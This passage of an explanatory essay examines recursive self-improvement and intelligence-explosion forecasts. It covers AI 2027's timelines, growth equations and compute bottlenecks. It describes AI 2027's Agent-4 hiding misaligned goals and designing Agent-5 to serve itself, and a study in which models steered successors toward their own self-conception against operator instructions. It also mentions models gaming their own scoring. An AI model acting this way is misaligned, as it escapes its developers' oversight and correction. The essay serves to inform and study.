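The later multipliers and dates are based on *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the story. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long people would need to complete it without AI help and with no more chips for training. They then estimated how much the AI of the time would speed up the work, and ran a simulation in which this multiplier rises during the step.

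| Milestone | Date in the "race" ending | Pace multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, or none if the coder is already a superhuman researcher |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

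The superhuman coder has a demanding definition. Using 5 per cent of its processing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that this would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. They estimated an overall multiplier of only 5, because somebody still has to choose the experiments, wait for them and interpret the results. (The story itself uses 4 for the same month.)

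The middle estimates for the three steps add up to 118 years of human work, which the forecast fits into about 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028. This requires multipliers far larger than any that anyone has measured. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the figure of 25 mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. They acknowledged their uncertainty, giving an 80 per cent range of 2.4 years to a million years for the 95-year step. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

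### What the authors now think of the dates

Most of the AI 2027 team never had 2027 as their median estimate, though many readers took it as the team's prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at publication that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028. The story stayed in 2027 because he still considered that the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning events would probably move more slowly.

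The forecast dates have since moved later. In May 2025, according to a note in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland changed the model in response to feedback and moved his estimate for the arrival of a superhuman coder later. By July, revisions had moved the median later by about a year and a half. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model and forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had.

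An important reason the group gave for the last change was that it now expected AI to help less before coding is fully automated. In the story, multipliers of 1.5, 2 and 3 bring the superhuman coder forward to March 2027. If early AI help is smaller than that, the feedback starts later, even if everything after it happens as in the story.

### The companies' own versions

Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to carry out this scenario, also describes it in *When AI builds itself*. In this June 2026 essay, Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement has not yet arrived and divides the company's history into stages. In 2021–2023 people wrote all the code. They then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could edit whole files. By mid-2026 the agents could run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In a final stage, dated "20XX?",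 agents build and train models themselves. This would be recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, which Anthropic says is not inevitable.

Anthropic reports that its models can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remain much weaker at choosing goals. It argues that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and models are good at this kind of work. If people mostly set directions while models do nearly everything else, each researcher can direct far more work than before, so Anthropic expects progress to keep accelerating even if the models never develop good research taste.

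That argument fails if the remaining human work becomes a bottleneck, as happened at Anthropic when models produced more code than people could keep up with reviewing. The essay explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process you haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI cuts the time for 90 per cent of the work to zero, the whole job goes at most ten times faster. With a multiplier of 50, such as Agent-4's, at most 2 per cent of the original work could continue at the old speed, unless the AI also chose better experiments and so needed fewer of them.

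The essay describes three possible futures:

- Progress stalls, perhaps because research taste doesn't come from more training or because there isn't enough energy or compute. Anthropic considers this unlikely.
- AI does most of the development, and people still set directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks this is where things are probably heading.
- AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic calls this plausible, and says that the pace would then depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems found more efficient methods.

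Anthropic sells the models it praises, so some scepticism is reasonable. But in private conversations, including some at their 2025 workshop, Toner and colleagues found that heavy use of AI inside the leading companies was "not merely marketing hype".

Toner and colleagues cite OpenAI's announced goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The superhuman AI researcher in *AI 2027* appears seven months earlier, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's milestone requires a system that does the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster and in many copies. A company could have a true automated researcher that was slower than this, or too expensive to run in large numbers, and its research would speed up much less.

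### Automation without an explosion

Many experts accept that AI will do more and more AI research but don't expect an explosion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought both sides together in July 2025 for the closed workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*. The participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues found that they often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works, and sorted these pictures into four models:

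- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research and each improvement helps with the next, so an initial productivity gain of perhaps 20 per cent becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. Bottlenecks appear, but faster research soon removes them.
- **Fizzle.** AI also does a growing share of the research, but the results aren't good enough to keep the improvements compounding. Capabilities level off fairly early.
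- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates some tasks, such as coding, but not others, such as inventing new research programmes or operating data centres. Progress stays at a manageable pace, with people closely involved.
- **Expanding pie.** Whenever AI takes over one kind of work, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind which AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

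The most interesting challenge to Eth and Davidson is the expanding pie, the possibility that the list of tasks to automate is not fixed. Their argument starts from the point at which AI can do every task. If the list keeps growing, AI may keep falling short of that point, even while the models improve quickly.

Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should prepare for one now. This is a modest conclusion, since people can prepare for an event they think improbable.

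Evidence may not settle the argument in time. In 2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software tools and predict a sudden improvement once someone fixed them. A growing list of automated tasks is also ambiguous. It looks like the start of an explosion to those who expect fast progress, but to those who expect slow progress it shows only that the easy tasks come first, because they are simple to describe and check. If progress has not stalled yet, there could be no barrier, or the models could have yet to reach it.

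The participants also disagreed about what full automation would mean outside the AI companies. Some thought it obvious that a system capable of doing all AI research could do most other things too. Others expected such a system to need large amounts of new data in each field, or slow trial and error that even the best human experts can't avoid. In that case, any large effect on medicine, manufacturing or politics would come some time after an AI company automated its research, and Toner and colleagues point out that governments could use that time to respond.

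## What improves what: a self-rewriting program or a company training successors

Good's argument applies to both scenarios because it covers any machines that design better machines. A seed AI designs a better version of itself, while the models at OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, design other models, with human staff and data centres around them. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, Good's idea is a feedback process in technology, which doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code.

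Recent definitions mostly describe the newer process. Field (2026), who interviewed 25 AI researchers, defines recursive self-improvement in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* as an AI being good enough at AI development to design the next, more powerful version of itself. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term far more broadly, to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work. The broadest definition covers any AI company whose engineers let a model fix bugs, but it is hard to name an existing system that clearly meets the strict definition, which allows no human involvement.

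### Four things called self-improvement

In its oldest sense, recursive self-improvement means a program editing its own code. Eurisko, Yudkowsky's favourite example, changed its own rules of thumb, including rules that helped to produce later changes. The strict definition requires this kind of process, but it also requires the gains to continue. As of 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no program that had sustained such gains. The Gödel machine, a provably optimal self-improving program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, exists only in theory.

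In the second sense, a model improves the software around it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, defines this software, the "harness", as everything that turns a model into an agent: its instructions, tools, memory, stored skills and the code that coordinates them. The harness is ordinary text and code, so the agent can read and edit it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it rewrites its own code. Chen and colleagues call such changes the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, and they are the closest that current systems come to the seed AI of 2001. An agent can keep making them for a while without people, and a better harness may help it find the next improvement. But the model's weights, which hold most of the agent's intelligence, stay the same.

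It also matters which part of the harness changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes local improvement, lasting adaptation, and "recursive development". An agent that corrects a draft makes a local improvement, which disappears when the task ends. An agent that saves a useful skill makes a lasting adaptation. Recursive development changes the procedures for producing and judging future updates, so an agent does it only if it rewrites the part of its harness that proposes and tests new skills.

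Third, a model can help to train a successor. In self-rewarding training, a language model scores its own answers, and the scores guide an update to its weights. The result is a different model, which may be better at both answering and scoring. But people choose the method and run the training, so this fails the strict definition. Chen and colleagues also report that self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, but works less well elsewhere, partly because models learn to exploit flaws in their own scoring. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

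The fourth sense applies to an organisation of people and models that gets better at research. Anthropic in mid-2026 is a good case: its models write code and run experiments, and the people who set directions use the results to build better models. It fails the strict definition for as long as those people are needed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple model of such an organisation, with three quantities:

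- the recursive gain, or how much a better model would raise research productivity if nothing held back its use;
- the "operational closure", the fraction of this gain that actually gets through;
- the delay before an improvement returns as greater research capability.

If a new model could raise productivity by 20 per cent, but people can review only half of what it produces, the realised gain is 10 per cent. An organisation can have high closure with many people still involved, as long as they evaluate and use the models' work efficiently.

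The strict definition is therefore a weaker test for an intelligence explosion, since a company with humans at several stages could improve its models much faster than a fully automatic loop that only edits a harness. The absence of humans matters a great deal for control, but it is a poor measure of speed. The four senses also explain some of the public confusion. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), OpenAI reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems while Anthropic was writing that the industry had not reached it. Both can be right if OpenAI meant the looser fourth sense and Anthropic meant a model that builds its successor alone. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that more AI participation doesn't by itself show that each round of improvement is helping with the next.

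### When companies train the improver

Yudkowsky expected the improver to be a program that people had written. In the modern scenario, the improver's abilities are in numerical weights that no one can read as code. A footnote in AI 2027 says that researchers "basically have to do psychology" on large networks, which means watching how they behave in various situations and piecing together the clues. In the story, Agent-3 has trillions of weights, and the safety team has worked out only some of the small circuits inside it.

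Yudkowsky listed "self-observation" among the advantages of a seed AI, which could replay a piece of its own thinking in slow motion and trace what caused what. Today's language models don't get this ability simply by being software. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that, without outside feedback, these models largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. Nearly all the new systems in their survey therefore check the model's work against something external, such as the result of running its code. The finding is about reasoning in text, so it doesn't prove that a model could never understand its own weights. But to do so, a model would probably have to study them as a human researcher does, with the same tools.

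The evidence so far has also gone against Yudkowsky's "sense for code". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked on language models at OpenAI, observed in 2022 that AI systems were learning to program with styles and tools similar to those humans use, without any new sense like the one Yudkowsky had imagined. They may still become far better programmers than people, but they would do so by practicing on human code.

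The advantages of copying and speed apply almost as fully to trained models, since weights are as easy to copy as a written program. AI Futures Project also describes a use for copying that was not needed in the seed AI scenario. In its story, OpenBrain gives Agent-3 the same problem twice, wiping its memory in between and describing the problem differently the second time. If the answers disagree, a supervising model reports it to a human.

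A seed AI could edit one part of itself, run the new version and undo the change if it failed. A company that wants a successor has to run experiments to find a better method, train a new model and then find out what it can do. Training adjusts a vast number of weights together, so a gain in one ability can come with unintended changes. Even an AI that thinks extremely fast would still have to wait for these steps, and this wait is the delay in the *Recursive Criticality* model.

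People also stay involved for a time, mostly to choose directions. Chen and colleagues split this job into checking whether a result is good and deciding what deserves checking. AI can take over more of the first part as automatic checks improve. Better checks don't help with the second, because they can only measure progress towards a target that somebody has already picked.

### Keeping goals and passing them on

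The seed AI had to keep its goals while it rewrote everything else. Yudkowsky's main treatment of this problem is *Creating Friendly AI*, one of the early works he later disowned. He reasoned that a program with full access to its own code can change any part of itself, including any rule its programmers add against harming people. He concluded that nobody can coerce a self-modifying AI, so the programmers have to build one that wants to be Friendly.

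Such an AI could also change its own goals, but Yudkowsky argued that it would have no reason to, because it would judge each possible change by the goals it has now. An AI that wants to help people can predict that a version of itself with harmful goals would do harm, so it would reject the change. He thought that if a safeguard followed from the AI's own goals, the AI would recreate it after it was removed, just as it would recreate a fast sorting algorithm. If someone replaced that algorithm with a slow one and deleted every memory of the original, an AI trying to become more intelligent would eventually notice the slow algorithm and invent a better one. A safeguard that didn't follow from the AI's goals would be like code that makes it believe the sky is green. It might work on a young AI, but a more mature one would notice the inconsistency and correct it.

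This reasoning protects bad goals just as well. An AI with slightly wrong goals would use those goals to judge any correction, and could reject it. Yudkowsky's answer was to make the AI treat anything the programmers wrote, including its goals, as evidence of what they thought was right. It could then correct their mistakes as it learned more. But the part of the AI that weighs this evidence could also be flawed, and he accepted that the AI would need some core desire to be Friendly from the start.

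Today's large neural networks are opaque to themselves and to us, so they fit both an easy and a hard assumption from his 2001 list. He counted "self-opaque neural nets" as the easier case, because an AI that can't understand its own goal system can't fully rewrite it or resist when programmers change it. But he considered it harder if people can't observe an AI's thoughts, because it could probably hide unfriendly ones.

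A model that helps to train its successor might pass on the goals its developers intended, its own goals, or neither. *AI 2027* includes both kinds of failure. In the story, OpenBrain trains its models to follow the Spec, a document that describes how they should behave. Tests of Agent-3 are inconclusive, since its behaviour is consistent both with having adopted the Spec and with biding its time. The company still uses Agent-3 to help align its successor, Agent-4. Most of Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part is meant to make it honest, but outside a narrow range of checkable subjects, the training can't distinguish honest claims from ones that merely look honest. Agent-4 ends up with goals that OpenBrain didn't intend and that Agent-3 didn't deliberately give it. Agent-3 can't supervise it properly, because Agent-4 is more capable and thinks in an internal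 "language" that Agent-3 can't follow.

The other failure comes in the "race" ending, where Agent-4 does most of the work on Agent-5 and designs it to make the world safe for Agent-4. This step requires more of the AI than the previous one, because Agent-4 has to put a chosen goal into a neural network and be confident that it has worked, which OpenBrain could not do. Agent-4 is a much better researcher than anyone at OpenBrain, so it might succeed. If it doubted that it could, it would have its own reason not to build a more powerful successor.

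*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes tests of whether real models would try to shape their successors in their own interest. Some of the models had been trained to identify with different things, such as their weights, their model family or their goals. In one scenario, the successor's objective was already fixed and these models decided how much of the training data should carry each self-conception. Depending on the version, they raised the share carrying their own self-conception to half in 67 to 88 per cent of responses. In another scenario, about half of the responses made the successor a continuation of the model, against the operator's instruction. Models without this training showed a similar pattern on a question about preferences. In 79 per cent of their responses, they chose a successor that kept the preferences and learned to identify with them.

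These are choices in test scenarios, and most of the figures come from models that researchers had trained to have a particular self-conception. The first result also concerns how a successor thinks of itself, not its objective, which was fixed. The result still makes the Agent-5 episode less far-fetched, because the models used their influence without anyone training them to take over a successor. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses a more direct question, in which a model has to choose between a successor that truly adopts the developers' specification and one that only appears to follow it while staying loyal to the model's own values. A capable model could easily guess which answer the examiners want, so a good score would be weak reassurance.

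An outsider's goals could also enter a company's models. Research models have insider access to the company's code, data and other models, and Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised one could subtly influence its successors. The original seed AI problem had no real equivalent, because its danger came from the programmers' mistakes and the AI's own changes. A model can also pass a flaw to the next one through the data or tests it prepares, even if it has no goals of its own.

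### Whether self-improvement has a starting point

*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a 2022 post that Nate Soares outlined and Rob Bensinger wrote up, defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's long interest in self-improving AI. They agreed that Yudkowsky's top guess in 2003 had been a small, clean AI that its designers understood, and that the institute had been slow to see how far deep learning (the training of large neural networks) might go. But they said the argument's real conclusion was broader, and that deep learning didn't change it: a sufficiently capable AI would improve until it left humans far behind. They added that if the first general AI had a complicated and messy mind, it might even do something drastic, such as develop nanotechnology, before it learned how to improve itself.

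A later review of the post objected that this made seed AI sound too much like a debating point, when the Singularity Institute had meant to build a seed AI. The institute's early plans support the objection, but this history doesn't settle whether the broader argument is right.

Christiano replied that improving AI is one job among many, so he expected AI to become better than humans at a lot of other work before it became better at AI research. Research itself also has many parts, and people would still add value in some after AI had taken over others. Progress would speed up over years as AI took over more of these parts, with no single threshold marking the start. By the time AI could do the research alone, it would already have been accelerating it for a while.

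Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky had a different picture. In that picture, an early AI can improve only parts of its own design and soon runs into diminishing returns. Then one innovation lets it improve enough parts to keep going without people, and progress speeds up sharply. Until then, humans do most of the research and the world looks fairly ordinary. Christiano made a prediction that would help distinguish the two pictures. He expected that when AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median guess of about a trillion.

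Soares answered that his view didn't depend much on recursive self-improvement. Human ancestors had crossed a threshold that chimpanzees had not, and afterwards humans improved their abilities far faster than evolution had. He expected that AI could cross a similar threshold, whether or not it was redesigning itself. He also conceded that he or Yudkowsky had probably confused this threshold with the one for self-improvement, and that self-improvement would be easier to start in a clean design than in a huge opaque model. Christiano asked whether any existing results in machine learning looked like such thresholds. Bensinger replied that in science, many things often suddenly make sense together. People developed physics, biology and economics within a few centuries without evolving a separate ability for each, so an AI that learned to do one science might quickly be able to do them all.

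Christiano also doubted that combining ideas from different fields would bring a sudden jump in AI research. He expected AI to develop new network designs slightly faster than people before it developed them radically faster. Another participant disagreed, because a language model's general accuracy at predicting text improves smoothly while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Combining ideas from two fields might be one such ability, and the first model to have it could produce several useful ideas at once.

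Christiano has the stronger case about how automation begins, since models entered AI research through ordinary programming, under human direction. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball also thought a single recognisable event unlikely, and wrote that in an important sense the automation was already happening. But he left open whether it would only speed up the field or fundamentally change AI itself. In the second case, Soares's threshold could still lie ahead, and a gradual start is no evidence against it.

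Christiano also objected to Yudkowsky's chain-reaction model, in which everything depends on whether k is above 1. He thought that even very weak systems could meet this condition, and that the outcome depends instead on how long an AI takes to make an improvement and how large the improvement is. The arithmetic of Fermi's pile supports him, because the k that produced rapid growth there would be far too low to do so if each round took as long as a training run.

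## Speed in theory: returns to research and the compute limit

A theory of takeoff speed has to weigh two effects of each improvement, which makes the machine a better researcher but also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Writers on both scenarios have framed the question this way. Yudkowsky and Bostrom relied mostly on analogies and evolutionary history to judge which effect would be stronger, while more recent authors use an equation with a number they can try to estimate.

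### The return on reinvested intelligence

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on bonds. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, while one who buys more bonds with it has an income that grows exponentially. He thought technology had so far been more like the first case, because the human brains developing it stayed much the same however good their tools became. An AI that redesigned itself would be like the second. He expected such a process either to peter out quickly or to explode, since anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had been exponential with human engineers, but Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if it stayed exponential once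 the improving computers were doing the engineering.

Hanson pointed to Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose laboratory developed the mouse. Engelbart hoped his team would use their tools to build better tools, and so on. The tools were remarkable, but the team never got far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback had been too weak, because the tools sped up only a small part of the work and left the engineers' brains unchanged. People now make a similar argument about coding models, which speed up programming but leave humans to choose the experiments.

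Yudkowsky's longest treatment, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), is about the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. Much of his evidence came from human evolution. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and natural selection produced the difference within a few million years, without foresight. He reasoned that if the returns to better brains had been falling steeply, selection would have stopped favouring them.

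This is suggestive, but natural selection responds to how much a better brain helps its owner survive and reproduce, which is different from how much research it takes to design a better mind. Yudkowsky presented the paper as the start of a research programme and didn't give a value for the return.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the optimisation power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power grows along with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If it falls, growth is faster than exponential, and if it rises quickly enough, growth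 slows down despite the extra effort.

Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is by itself close to a definition, since anyone who expects a slow takeoff can say that recalcitrance will be high. He had no way to measure recalcitrance, but he argued from particular cases that it might be low around the human level, and he thought a takeoff lasting decades unlikely.

### The growth equation

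The newer literature replaces recalcitrance with r, the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Let A be software capability and R the total research effort so far, with both set to 1 at the start. Then

A = R^r

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort added each month is proportional to A. This determines how the doubling time changes:

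1. For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. The workforce doing that research has meanwhile doubled.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

At r = 1 the doubling time never changes, which is Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance. The table shows what happens when r is above or below 1, if the first doubling takes four months.

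| r | First five doublings, in months | Total for the first five | Total for the next five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4, 3.2, 2.5, 2, 1.6 | 13 months | 4 months |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 months | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8, 13.1 | 40 months | 14½ years |

Yudkowsky was right that the middle case is narrow, because it requires r to be exactly 1. But his two alternatives, fizzling out and exploding, diverge gradually. Five doublings make the software 32 times better, and the process that eventually fizzles takes about three times as long to complete them as the one that explodes. The difference becomes enormous over the next five doublings.

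The equation also implies that high returns alone can't produce a takeoff measured in hours or weeks. However large r is, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, so the whole series takes at least twice as long as the first doubling. If the first doubling takes four months, the first five take at least about eight months, even if r is enormous. A takeoff that lasts weeks from start to finish therefore needs a first doubling of days or weeks.

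How fast the takeoff appears depends on when you start measuring. At r = 1.5, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 19 months. Forethought roughly estimates that software could improve about 10¹² times before reaching physical limits, which is about 40 doublings. In this example, the first 13 would take more than 18 months and the other 27 less than one month. People who noticed only the last month would reasonably call it a hard takeoff. In practice, training runs and experiments would probably slow those last doublings.

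Critics of the idea often observe that discoveries get harder to find, and this is well supported. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort. The equation already allows for this. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 59 per cent more research than the last, and an automated workforce still speeds up. The dispute is therefore about how quickly discoveries get harder, and settling it requires data.

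### Estimating r

The definition of r doesn't depend on who does the research, so people can estimate it from the human era by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of results. Forethought's Eth and Davidson relied mainly on an analysis of image recognition by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training these systems doubled about every nine months. With the number of researchers in the field as the measure of effort, Epoch's central estimate for r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were:

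- 0.8 for computer chess;
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method for allocating limited resources;
- 1.6 for how little data reinforcement learning needs;
- 3.5 for programs that check whether a logical formula can be true.

For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of roughly 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of about 4, which they advised readers to treat with particular caution.

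They then made three adjustments. Training efficiency is only one source of progress, and its gains multiply with those from fine-tuning and from running models faster, so r might be up to twice as high. Software also gives models new abilities, which efficiency figures don't fully measure, and this might double r again. Applying these first two adjustments to the data gave a range for r of about 1 to 4. Finally, they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, because all this progress happened while the supply of chips was growing quickly.

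Eth and Davidson gave two reasons for that last cut. More chips allow more experiments, and they may also make new discoveries available. At each new scale of hardware, researchers could find the easy algorithms that work only at that scale, but on fixed hardware they would run out of these. Some evidence supports the second reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the algorithms for the main phase of training improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale but 2.5 a year at the largest.

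Each of the three adjustments is a judgement rather than a measurement, and each could change the estimate of r by a factor of about 2. These judgements therefore largely determine whether r falls above or below the threshold of 1. The range of 0.5 to 2 leaves that question open, though it does exclude the steepest diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated the return from the AI companies themselves. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute were all tripling each year. Each doubling of effort then brings one doubling of efficiency, so the return is exactly 1. But they also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when it includes everything done to a model, which would raise the return to about 2.1. They counted compute as part of the research effort, so their number doesn't show how well researchers would do without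 more chips.

In an August 2025 follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how fast and how large an intelligence explosion might be by running a simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. They guessed that an explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress, measured at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

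The size of a software intelligence explosion depends heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* bases its estimate of those limits on asking people how far efficiency might go beyond that of the human brain. In the paper's online discussion, one author called these estimates especially speculative and accepted that a much wider range would be fair, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Higher limits would let an explosion run for longer but wouldn't do much to speed up its first year.

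### When experiments need chips

So far, the equation has treated researchers as the only thing research needs. Real AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A company with ten million automated researchers and the same data centre as before might find most of them waiting for their turn. Economists describe this kind of situation with a formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights, research effort is

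F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is the compute for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and both start at 1. The substitution parameter ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how easily one replaces the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is negative, each is to some degree indispensable.

Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and F approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). Unlimited researchers would speed up research by at most this factor. At ρ = −1 the cap is 2, and at ρ = −0.2 it is 2⁵, or 32.

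| Research labour | Speed-up at ρ = −1 | Speed-up at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 2.0 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 |

Both values of ρ make compute a bottleneck, but the seemingly small difference between them has a large effect on how fast research could go. With a cap of 2, full automation would change little, at most doubling the pace of research. With a cap of 32, a company could do more than two and a half years of ordinary research in a month before it hit the limit. The caps also depend on the weights, and fall to 1.5 and about 7.6 if chips have two-thirds of the weight.

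Once research effort reaches its cap, diminishing returns slow progress until there are more chips. This is why Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made substitution the main condition for an explosion on fixed hardware. They measure it by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma) = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, an explosion requires roughly that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, it requires each discovery to make the next proportional gain easier to find, even for a research staff of constant size. Under that condition, human researchers could have set off an explosion without automation, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

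Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies spend their money. Wages at these companies have risen a great deal relative to the price of computing. If chips can easily replace people, a company facing such a change should buy far more computing per employee; otherwise, the ratio should barely change. Their data covered OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 data points, each for one company in one year.

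The estimate of σ depended on the choice of second input. With raw compute, σ was 2.58, which implies that researchers and chips are good substitutes and the bottleneck is weak. The estimate fell to −0.10 when the second input was the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. These models had grown so fast that each such experiment had become more expensive even as computing got cheaper. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

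Neither number is reliable. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much. Even the ratio for 2024 is in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A different but constant ratio would leave the estimates of σ unchanged, but the large gap between the figures is still a concern.

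Whitfill and Wu also report that their results held up qualitatively when they varied the method. That is a generous description of the first version, whose σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently. But a value so close to 1 would change little in practice, since it corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and, with equal weights, a cap of more than 300 times. A comment on an Epoch AI post similarly argues that the real question is how much a compute bottleneck matters, not just whether there will be one.

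### Davidson's reply

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note that he labelled as rough, calls this objection one of the strongest against a software intelligence explosion. His tentative view was that a shortage of compute was more likely to slow the later stages than to prevent the early ones. A cap of 32 leaves plenty of room at the beginning, and economists' estimates of ρ come from ordinary industries, where nobody has multiplied the workforce by a thousand while holding everything else fixed.

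Eth and Davidson had already listed ways around a shortage of chips. Automated researchers could find the bugs in an experiment before running it, choose the most promising experiments, stop each as soon as the result is clear, and analyse it much more thoroughly than people have time for. They could also work more on prompting, fine-tuning and the software around the model, which need less compute. And they could test ideas on small models; OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

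Their other reply was that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a researcher can train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments of that size. This works only if experiments of a fixed size remain informative. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same efficiency gains also let the company train a larger or better model with the same chips. If a useful experiment has to be close to the size of the leading model, the number the company can run stays the same.

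The two sides therefore differ most over whether discoveries on small models carry over to large ones. If they usually do, the first of Whitfill and Wu's versions is closer to the truth, and better researchers can get by with the chips they have. Some properties of models, such as accuracy at predicting text, have followed smooth trends as models grew. This supports Davidson's view, but predicting how a known design will perform at a larger size is easier than predicting which of many new designs will keep their advantage in larger models.

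### What data could settle

In 2025 Whitfill also wrote an article with Anson Ho of Epoch AI, arguing that the existing data cannot settle the matter. Their estimates of r, based on counts of published papers, had central values above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Language models had the highest central value, and their whole 90 per cent range lay above 1. But all the estimates were very uncertain, and Ho and Whitfill didn't trust them. Counts of papers on language models leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, and data from AI companies leave out research done at universities. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, which hides any recent acceleration.

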